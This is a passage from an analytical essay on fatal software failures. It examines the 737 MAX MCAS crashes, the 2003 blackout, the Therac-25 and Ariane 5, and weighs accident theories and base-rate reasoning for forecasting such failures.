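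The estimate of excess deaths also depends on how many days are counted. Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found a clear excess in Spain when they counted deaths over a full week. One possible reason is that the blackout killed very frail people who would otherwise have died later that week. In New York, Anderson and Bell found that the deaths had not simply come a few days early, and that the risk of death stayed higher for the rest of the month.

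Nobody has a comparable estimate for the whole area of the 2003 blackout. Scaling New York's 90 deaths from about 8 million people to 50 million gives roughly 560. Scaling the Iberian estimates from about 55 million people to the same 50 million gives about 160. Both figures are crude, because New York has unusually many tall buildings and the Iberian outage lasted only about ten hours in mild weather. But both exceed 100, so the blackout may have passed the threshold for a serious disaster on deaths as well as on cost. Whether a forecasting question would count those deaths depends on its rules for indirect harm.

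The blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States, plus the Canadian losses. The only estimate of deaths for 2003 is about 90 in New York City, which comes to $900 million at Manifold's rate of $10 million per death. There was one harmful event, and by April 2004 GE knew of no other system where the error had appeared.

Withdrawal took at least eight weeks because GE had to find the error first. GE sent a patch to all its XA/21 customers that autumn. FirstEnergy had decided to replace the system well before the blackout but was still using it in February 2004. That month, ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) quoted an order that the company install every necessary fix until the replacement was ready. NERC's deadline for that work was 30 June 2004, ten and a half months after the blackout.

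## Boeing 737 MAX: flight-control software that trusted one sensor

On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots fought it, until each aircraft crashed. In the 2003 blackout, by contrast, operators did too little because their alarm software had stopped giving alerts. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the flight-control software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), before the first crash.

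### Why Boeing added MCAS

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases the angle and, up to a point, the lift. Past that point the wings lose lift and the aircraft *stalls*. It then drops until the pilots lower the nose and air flows smoothly over the wings again.

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower the nose. Pilots move the smaller one, the elevator, by pushing or pulling the control column. It is attached to the larger one, the *horizontal stabiliser*, which an electric motor tilts to keep the aircraft in balance. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator can't overcome it, however hard the pilots pull.

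In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits so low that the previous version's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack, where engine thrust now pushed the nose up even further. Test pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken in a tight, fast turn required for certification, although the rules call for the resistance to change smoothly.

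Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS would tilt the stabiliser to lower the nose. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the aim was to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in that situation.

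### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and manoeuvres that airline passengers would rarely experience, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing let MCAS activate in those conditions too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The larger movement made sense because slower air exerts less force on the tail.

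The limit applied to each activation separately, so two activations at the new limit could tilt the stabiliser by 5 degrees if the pilots did nothing. At the old limit, the same movement would have taken nine activations.

Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them, and never compared the two. Boeing had already designed a safer MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

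Angle-of-attack sensors stick out into the air, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. CNN, cited by the House committee, counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. Another engineer thought repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

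Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary, partly because they thought other systems would also react to a bad sensor and the effect of MCAS would be small by comparison. Boeing later said its experts had expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar techniques. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

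### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that a Florida repair company had calibrated wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor's reading was too high and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches or the unexpected movement of the stabiliser.

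A different crew took the aircraft out the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The false reading led to the crash in several steps:

1. The faulty sensor reported a dangerously high angle of attack. This set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and also produced false airspeed and altitude readings.
2. The crew retracted the flaps, the extra wing surfaces that aircraft use at take-off, and MCAS became active.
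3. MCAS tilted the stabiliser and the nose dropped.
4. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, but the sensor still reported a high angle, so MCAS activated again.
5. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, until the stabiliser forced the aircraft into a dive that the pilots could not stop.

Flight 610 hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two activations of the software without any correction made the control column "too heavy" to move.

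On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off normally from Addis Ababa with no known technical problem. Its left sensor then began giving false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346. An Indonesian diver also died during the search for flight 610.

### Why this was a requirements error

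MCAS largely worked as Boeing had designed it. It could act on a single angle-of-attack sensor, move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and activate again if the reading was still too high. As with the acid tank's stuck float, the program had no instructions for handling a faulty sensor, even when the plane's other sensor gave a different reading.

This can be called a requirements error because a programmer who perfectly implemented Boeing's detailed rules for MCAS would have produced the same crashes. One reasonable objection is that MCAS broke its specification. Boeing's requirements said that it must "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and must not interfere with recovery from a dive, and MCAS violated both. But these were general goals, and software that followed the detailed rules could not meet them with a faulty sensor.

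Boeing repaired MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counteract it with the control column. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, though not which reading is correct. MCAS can then safely stay off, because pilots rarely need it.

A second software fault was closer to a coding error. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The supplier's software linked this alert to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing blamed the supplier, but Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem.

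Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have led mechanics to the bad sensor after the flight from Denpasar, before flight 610 took off.

### The missing seconds

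Aircraft safety engineers classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the classification determines how much protection the design needs. A *catastrophic* failure is one that would probably kill many of the people on board. Under guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), no single component should be able to cause one. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation one level lower, as *hazardous*, so its assessment did not require a second sensor.

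That classification depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a false activation would look like a *runaway stabiliser*, a known emergency in which the motor keeps turning and pilots flip the cutout switches to stop it. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and correct that emergency within four seconds.

Boeing tested this in a simulator in late 2012. One test pilot, working closely with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover. The engineer who reported the tests asked whether Boeing should classify the failure as catastrophic, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the lower classification. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing said it had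 no duty to tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the result, and the committee found no evidence that it had.

The test was also easier than the real emergency in several ways:

- Boeing ran it more than three years before it increased the power of MCAS, and did not repeat the failure analysis afterwards.
- The test pilots were expecting something to go wrong, unlike an airline crew shortly after take-off.
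- The assessment did not consider all the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found this omission in 2019.
- Boeing described the failure as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway" and teamwork between the pilots, but did not train airline pilots to recognise MCAS.

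An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to respond.

When a person serves as the interlock, safety depends on how reliably that person responds under pressure. Suppose a sensor fails in a way that triggers MCAS on one flight in a million. If one crew in 100 fails to respond correctly, one flight in 100 million will crash. If one crew in two fails, the rate rises to one in two million. The same sensor and software can therefore look acceptable or dangerous depending on how often crews fail to respond correctly, which Boeing had barely measured. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, even after the crashes Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

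### What Boeing left out

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

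In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call the function MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an older feature that also moved the stabiliser. This description was technically accurate but misleading, because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster and had never flown on a commercial aircraft.

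On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

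Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS. It told regulators about the system many times, sometimes calling it new, and says that FAA staff saw the expanded version during test flights. But the information was scattered among offices, and Boeing did not update some of the certification documents after the redesign. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees approved much of the work on the agency's behalf. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes a government review that found the FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. This made it hard for the agency to question assumptions about the software.

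### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved without their command. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

About a month after the crash, the FAA estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or one every 2.9 years, if nobody fixed the problem (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). According to FlightGlobal, the FAA used its Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology, which it uses to decide how urgently to act on a defect. The estimate also relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after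 first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019).

In outline, an estimate of this kind multiplies three numbers:

expected accidents = number of flights × chance that a false reading triggers MCAS × chance that the crew fails to recover.

To see what 15.4 accidents implied, suppose each aircraft makes 2,000 flights a year for 45 years. The fleet then makes

4,800 × 2,000 × 45 = 432 million flights,

and the estimate works out at one fatal accident in about 28 million flights. At the previous 737's rate of one fatal crash per 10 million flights, the same fleet would have about 43 crashes from all causes. A single defect would therefore have added more than a third to the total.

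Over a few months, however, the same rate looks reassuring. At most about 250 MAX aircraft were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, judging by the number with a sensor alert that didn't work. If an average of 300 were flying in the 132 days between that crash and the Ethiopian one, they made about 217,000 flights. At the FAA's rate, the chance of another MCAS crash in that time was less than 1 per cent. So the agency could expect 15 crashes in the long run and still believe it had time to wait for a software update.

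The true risk was probably much higher than the FAA's figure implied. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives an industry estimate, based on unofficial data, of about two fatal accidents per million flights by the time of the grounding, more than 50 times the FAA's implied rate. Two crashes are a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.24 to 7.2 crashes per million flights, but even the low end is nearly seven times the FAA's implied rate. If the fleet took years to reach 4,800 aircraft, the 15.4 accidents would be spread over fewer flights and the gap would narrow, but it would probably not close.

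Overestimating how often pilots would recover could explain most of the difference. Of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation, two failed to recover, and the third had an extra pilot to help. If the analysts had assumed that one crew in 100 would fail, using two in three instead would raise the estimated risk 67-fold. The FAA also made its estimate before January 2019, when it began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS.

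Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX after seeing the estimate, and said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten accidents or fewer. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, an FAA representative replied that the agency had known from the start that the aircraft was unsafe without action, and that these analyses often overstate the danger. That may be true in general, but it was a poor reason for confidence when a new aircraft had already crashed and the estimate depended on an untested assumption. Airbus was more cautious in 2025, when it recalled A320s for a software repair after an incident in which nobody died.

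The estimate also drew criticism from outside Congress. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a review by the National Academies of Sciences that made 13 recommendations for improving the method, although the FAA would not discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that a later government review found that the agency's guidance was a decade old and that it lacked measurable data on how people behave in emergencies.

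After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA waited three days for flight data while other countries grounded the aircraft. Airlinerwatch's *FAA ignored engineers advice to ground* (2023) reports that an FAA engineer had drafted an analysis putting the risk at 13 times the agency's limit. Managers never reviewed the draft because it was unfinished and lacked detailed data. AVweb's more favourable account says the agency was waiting for evidence, not overruling its staff. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA completed another risk assessment on 12 March and was checking satellite data for similarities between the crashes. It grounded the MAX the next day. Nobody was harmed during those three days, but the earlier decision to keep the aircraft flying while waiting for a repair had made the second crash possible.

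### The dispute over causes

The official investigators all found that MCAS contributed to the crashes, but they disagree about how much blame belongs to the pilots, the airlines and the people who maintained the aircraft.

The House committee put most of the responsibility on Boeing and the FAA. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which might be a reason for caution, but they drew on Boeing's documents and interviews with its managers. The committee also defended the pilots as experienced. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207.

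Indonesia's final report identified nine contributing factors. In its view, Boeing's design set off the disaster, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The factors included design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019), as well as pilot errors (Creedy). The repair company had calibrated the sensor wrongly, and investigators rejected the mechanic's photographs of the installation because they showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance would probably have saved flight 610, but the design fault would have remained in every other MAX.

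In their final report, from December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on MCAS. According to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), the NTSB objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. The NTSB also disputed their explanation for the false reading, finding that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It said they had left this evidence out of their report. It called their complaint about missing information on MCAS misleading, because Boeing had sent that information to all operators four months before the crash.

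The NTSB argued, in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. French investigators accepted the findings about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's actions, especially between the loss of the vane and when MCAS first activated, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*.

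Both sides had some stake in the dispute. The Ethiopian government owned the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of the United States, where the aircraft was built and certified. The NTSB is probably right that the crew could have saved flight 302, since the Denpasar crew had survived the same kind of failure. But designers cannot count on pilots to recover just because recovery is possible. After the first crash, regulators required airlines to give pilots written instructions but did not require formal training, and the instructions did not prevent the second crash. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not leave "inadvertent traps" for pilots to overcome.

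The possible bird strike also matters less to the question of responsibility than it might seem. If a bird did hit the sensor, nobody at the airline caused the false reading, and one collision with a small vane was enough to start the sequence. Another sensor on the same aircraft could have exposed the error. The pilots could reasonably have done better, but Boeing could have designed the system so that they didn't have to.

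### Deaths, cost and time to withdrawal

The 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people, not counting a diver who died during the search after the first crash. At Manifold's rate of about $10 million per death, that comes to nearly $3.5 billion. The day before the first crash, the same plane had a near miss on a flight from Denpasar.

In January 2020, with the MAX still grounded, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and extra production costs. Almost all of this came from the grounding rather than the physical loss of two airliners.

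The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the Lion Air crash and three days after Flight 302 crashed. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Airfreight News' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. Investigators found further safety problems during that time, though some people had expected a quick software update.

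## What the four failures have in common and where they differ

Grounding the 737 MAX immediately after its first crash would have saved fewer than half of the victims, whereas promptly withdrawing the Therac-25 would have prevented every death from an overdose. A forecaster has to work out which features of these cases are likely to recur and which are specific to one machine.

| Case | Type of fault | Route to harm | Missing defence | Warning before the worst event | What ended the harm |
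|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Coding errors | Wrong command | Hardware interlock between beam and turntable | Burned patients at other hospitals | Regulators stopped routine use |
| Ariane 5 | Requirements error | Loss of control | A backup without the same fault | None in flight; engineers had noted the risky variable | The rocket destroyed itself |
| 2003 blackout | Coding error, and no requirement to check the alarms | Loss of information | A test of whether the alarms worked | Phone calls from a neighbouring utility and a power plant | The grid split into pieces |
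| 737 MAX | Requirements error | Wrong command | Comparison with the second sensor | A simulator test in 2012 and a near miss the day before | Regulators grounded the fleet |

In all four cases the harm stopped before anyone had repaired the software. Faster repairs could have helped, but the quickest way to protect people was to stop using the machine, and regulators could order that without understanding the fault.

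### Three routes to harm

A *wrong command* puts equipment into a dangerous state while the control system is still running. The Therac-25 turned on a beam that did not match the position of its turntable, and MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was not stalling. *Loss of control* means nothing is steering the equipment properly, as when both of Ariane 5's navigation units shut down. *Loss of information* means the equipment still responds, but the people in charge do not know what state it is in. FirstEnergy's operators could have disconnected some customers before the blackout spread, but for most of the afternoon they saw no reason to.

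Ariane 5 is a borderline case, because its main computer did send a wrong command to the nozzles after mistaking a diagnostic pattern for flight data. But ignoring the pattern would not have saved the rocket, because it would still have had no way to determine its orientation.

Each route calls for a different safeguard. In the acid tank, a separate float switch blocks a wrong command to open the valve. A valve that springs shut when it loses its signal protects against a crashed computer. Neither would reveal that the operator's display had frozen at 60 per cent. Detecting that requires a regular check that the readings are still changing.

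Machines also differ in whether they can enter a safe state at any moment. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. The rule works because there is little other traffic, so aborting is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

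The Therac-25 could always turn its beam off, and MCAS could safely have stayed off when its sensors disagreed, so a simple shutoff device would have worked in both cases. Ariane 5 could not safely shut down its guidance in flight, and the rule that shut down its navigation units caused its destruction. Switching off when in doubt is therefore a good rule for a radiotherapy machine but not for a rocket's guidance system.

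### Which generalisations hold

| Statement | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 | 2003 blackout | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was small | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The software was new, or in use outside its original conditions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No working independent defence covered the hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People had to rescue the system without the information to do so | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
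| Somebody dismissed earlier signs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The fault was small in all four cases, but this is of little use in forecasting. Large programs contain many small faults that never hurt anyone, so a fault's size is not a guide to whether it is dangerous. Its size also does not limit the damage, since a clash lasting milliseconds in one alarm program contributed to a blackout affecting 50 million people.

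Three of the four failures involved software used in new conditions. The Therac-25 reused routines from machines with hardware interlocks, Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory than Ariane 4, and Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The blackout is the exception, because FirstEnergy had run its alarm system for eight years. New conditions are a good reason to expect trouble, but even when conditions haven't changed, a long record is only moderately reassuring.

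In a loose sense, all four systems also lacked an independent defence. AECL removed hardware interlocks. According to Fleischman and Crawford's *What Have We Learned from Hard Experience?*, Boeing reduced the number of sensors needed to confirm the condition that triggered MCAS from two to one. The MAX still carried a second angle-of-attack sensor, but MCAS did not use it. Ariane 5's backup had the same fault as the main unit. The regional coordinator MISO could have acted as an independent observer before the blackout, but its own software was not working properly that afternoon. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a defence works and can detect the particular hazard, not just whether one exists.

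In three of the four failures, people were a poor last defence because they lacked information they needed. The Therac-25's operator saw only the words "Malfunction 54", the Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS, and FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms. Ariane 5 broke up about two seconds after losing its guidance, too quickly for a person to help.

Warning signs also preceded three of the failures, but they varied greatly in strength. Boeing and the FAA kept the MAX flying after a crash that killed everyone on board, while FirstEnergy's operators dismissed phone calls on the afternoon of the blackout. Ariane 5 failed on its first flight without any earlier sign of trouble, although its engineers had identified the dangerous variable in their analysis.

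Four cases cannot support strong claims about frequency. If a feature appears in a share *p* of all such accidents, the chance of finding it in four randomly chosen ones is *p*⁴. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

So even a feature found in all four cases might occur in only about half of similar accidents. The same method gives a lower limit of about 25 per cent for a feature found in three of the four. These cases are also famous ones rather than a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

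### Checking the pattern against other accidents

Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared Ariane 5 with four other losses from the late 1990s:

- Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere because a program on the ground produced thruster data in imperial units instead of metric ones.
- Mars Polar Lander probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the surface, because its software mistook a false signal from the unfolding legs for a landing.
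- A Titan rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered one constant incorrectly.
- Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, after making errors in changes to its operating procedures. They regained contact four months later.

The pattern from the main cases largely holds here. People saw warning signs before three of these four losses and did not act on them properly. In the same three, people on the ground lacked information they needed to rescue the mission. Mars Polar Lander is the exception on both counts, and like Ariane 5 it had to operate without human help in its final moments. The Titan loss resembles the blackout because the programme office had cut back its oversight of software it considered "mature, stable".

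The Titan warning nearly reached the right people. Before the launch, a guidance engineer saw that the rocket was not sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. She left a voicemail for engineers in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers later called the supervisor, who could not find the email during the call. They never spoke to the guidance engineer, and nobody had the job of following up her warning.

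Leveson also found that in four of the five losses, software was performing a function that was unnecessary, either entirely or at that moment. Among the main cases, this is true only of Ariane 5. Simplifying software is still sensible, but unnecessary functions are a poor guide to which control system will fail next.

Leveson attributes all five losses except perhaps Titan's to software that did what its requirements specified. Mars Climate Orbiter may be another exception. According to its developers, the specification required metric units and the program did not supply them, which would make it a coding error. According to a journalist, nobody specified the units. Leveson also cites better evidence for requirements errors, a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz traced the dangerous ones most often to flawed requirements and misunderstandings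 about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Testers found these errors before they could cause an accident, so the sample is not limited to disasters.

The Titan loss also shows the danger of forecasting from past accidents. The Titan risk analysis considered only problems from earlier launches, and rated the preparation of software constants as low risk because it had never gone wrong. Software can fail in many ways, so a list of past faults is a bad guide to the next one. Past accidents are more useful for finding missing defences, since one interlock can block many faults.

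Fleischman and Crawford compare the Therac-25 with the 737 MAX. Both manufacturers redesigned an existing product under commercial pressure and gave new software a critical role. Both also got easier approval by presenting the new product as largely equivalent to the old one. Ariane's engineers relied on similarity too when they kept software that had worked on the previous rocket, as did managers of Mars Climate Orbiter when they accepted that its software was "just like" that of an earlier mission. The argument from similarity does not apply to FirstEnergy, which had kept using the same alarm system.

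Fleischman and Crawford also compare AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement in safety with an estimate by Boeing. According to press reports that they cite, Boeing calculated that one type of MCAS failure would occur about once in 223 trillion flight hours. The MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year. At that rate, Boeing should have expected to wait

223,000,000,000,000 / 118,000 ≈ 1.9 billion years.

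The fleet would have flown more hours as it grew, but no plausible growth could make that figure credible. Like AECL's hazard analysis, the analysis behind it probably left out a way for the system to fail.

Fleischman and Crawford's comparison is useful but limited, because they chose two cases that were alike and relied on journalism for the MAX. They also suggest that the software team should have asked whether one fragile sensor was enough. Someone at Boeing did ask, three years before the crashes, so a duty to raise concerns would have achieved little without a duty to answer them.

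### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to a table like the one above is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Investigators already know which fault to look for and which memo turned out to matter. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board observed that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Leveson notes that after an accident it is always easy to devise a test that would have caught the error, but hard to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand.

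To see how misleading this can be, suppose that 100 projects use critical software and two end in disaster. Investigators find that managers dismissed a warning in both. If managers also dismissed warnings in 49 of the 98 successful projects, then the chance of disaster after a dismissed warning is

2 / (2 + 49) ≈ 4 per cent.

Projects with dismissed warnings had about twice the average risk, but 96 per cent of them still turned out well. Someone who read only the two accident reports would think the danger was far greater.

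The best reply is to compare systems that had the same fault but different defences. The Therac-20 contained the data-entry error that killed patients in Tyler, but because it had interlocks, the error only blew fuses. This comparison does not depend on what anyone should have noticed. The comparison for the MAX is weaker. The crew of the flight from Denpasar faced the same false readings as the crew of flight 610 the next morning, and survived with a third pilot's help. The blackout has no equally good comparison.

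Documents written before an accident can prove that someone foresaw the danger. Canada's radiation regulator, for example, asked for an independent interlock on the Therac-25 before anyone had died of an overdose, so at least one expert saw the interlock's value. But such documents don't prove that managers could have picked the warning out from all the others. Managers would find it much harder to mistake a crash or a burned patient for a routine concern.

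The argument for independent defences is therefore less vulnerable to hindsight bias than the argument about ignored warnings. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that conservative engineering and keeping software out of critical functions helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. That is consistent with the pattern, although many other things could explain why none occurred.

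### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." In his theory, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that backups can make matters worse by adding complexity.

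This explains the last minutes of the blackout, when correctly working relays spread the overload, better than it explains anything in the other three cases. A draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008) describes a contrasting case. In September 1991 a New York telephone centre switched to its own generators during a heatwave, but a wrongly set relay stopped them from supplying power. Batteries took over for about six hours. Some alarms did not work, others rang where nobody heard them, and the technicians responsible were away at a class about a new alarm system. When the batteries ran down, air traffic controllers lost contact with their pilots, and airlines cancelled more than 400 flights. As in Ohio, people did not learn of a failure in time, but no aircraft crashed, because air traffic had enough slack for pilots to switch to other frequencies and divert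 to other airports.

Perrow's theory fits the Therac-25 badly, because the machine was small and a simple interlock would have prevented the deaths. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some industries' coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct mistakes.

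*High-reliability theory* began as an optimistic reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid operators and other organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They concluded that good organisations can prevent accidents by constantly looking for signs of failure, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to people with direct experience.

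The theory best explains why the Therac-25 kept hurting people. AECL dismissed reports of injuries, while the hospital physicist in Tyler tracked down the malfunction. It also explains why FirstEnergy's staff made so little of the calls they received. Ariane 5 is harder to explain this way, because the inquiry board praised the programme's engineering and documentation, and even a careful organisation can lose a rocket if its members all share a wrong assumption.

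Leveson and colleagues object that the theory's founders studied organisations with good records without showing that the organisations' habits caused those records. Many of these organisations also had unusual advantages, such as stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge and safety as their main purpose. Leveson's spacecraft study has the reverse selection problem, because it covers only losses. Studying only successes or only losses doesn't show how often the same habits lead to the opposite result.

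Leveson's approach, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first write down the constraints a system must never violate, such as "no X-ray-strength beam unless the X-ray equipment is in place". They then ask how every part of the wider system, from software to managers and regulators, enforces each constraint. An accident means this enforcement was inadequate, whether or not any component broke.

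Every controller in STAMP also has a model of the process it controls, and accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality. All four cases fit this. The Therac-25's program treated the beam and turntable as ready when their settings did not match, and MCAS relied on a false angle-of-attack reading. Ariane 5's main computer corrected a deviation that did not exist, while FirstEnergy's operators believed their grid was secure. STAMP explains Ariane 5 especially well, because the navigation units followed their specification and no operator made a mistake.

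STAMP's breadth is also a weakness. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce, so a good fit with four known disasters is weak evidence for the theory. STAMP is more impressive when engineers use it in advance. Leveson and colleagues applied it to NASA's plans for returning people to the Moon. In their model, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of extra rework, and made the design much less safe. Engineers could in principle check this prediction.

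### What each would predict for a new technology

Perrow's theory implies that a new technology will become more dangerous as people connect it tightly to other systems, even if its operators are competent. Perrow forecast in the 2008 draft that a software failure might kill 1,000 or more people within perhaps five or ten years. He kept the same period in the published version (Perrow, 2011), which moved the later date from 2018 to 2021. The forecast now looks too pessimistic, since the two MAX crashes, the deadliest failures considered here, together killed about a third that many.

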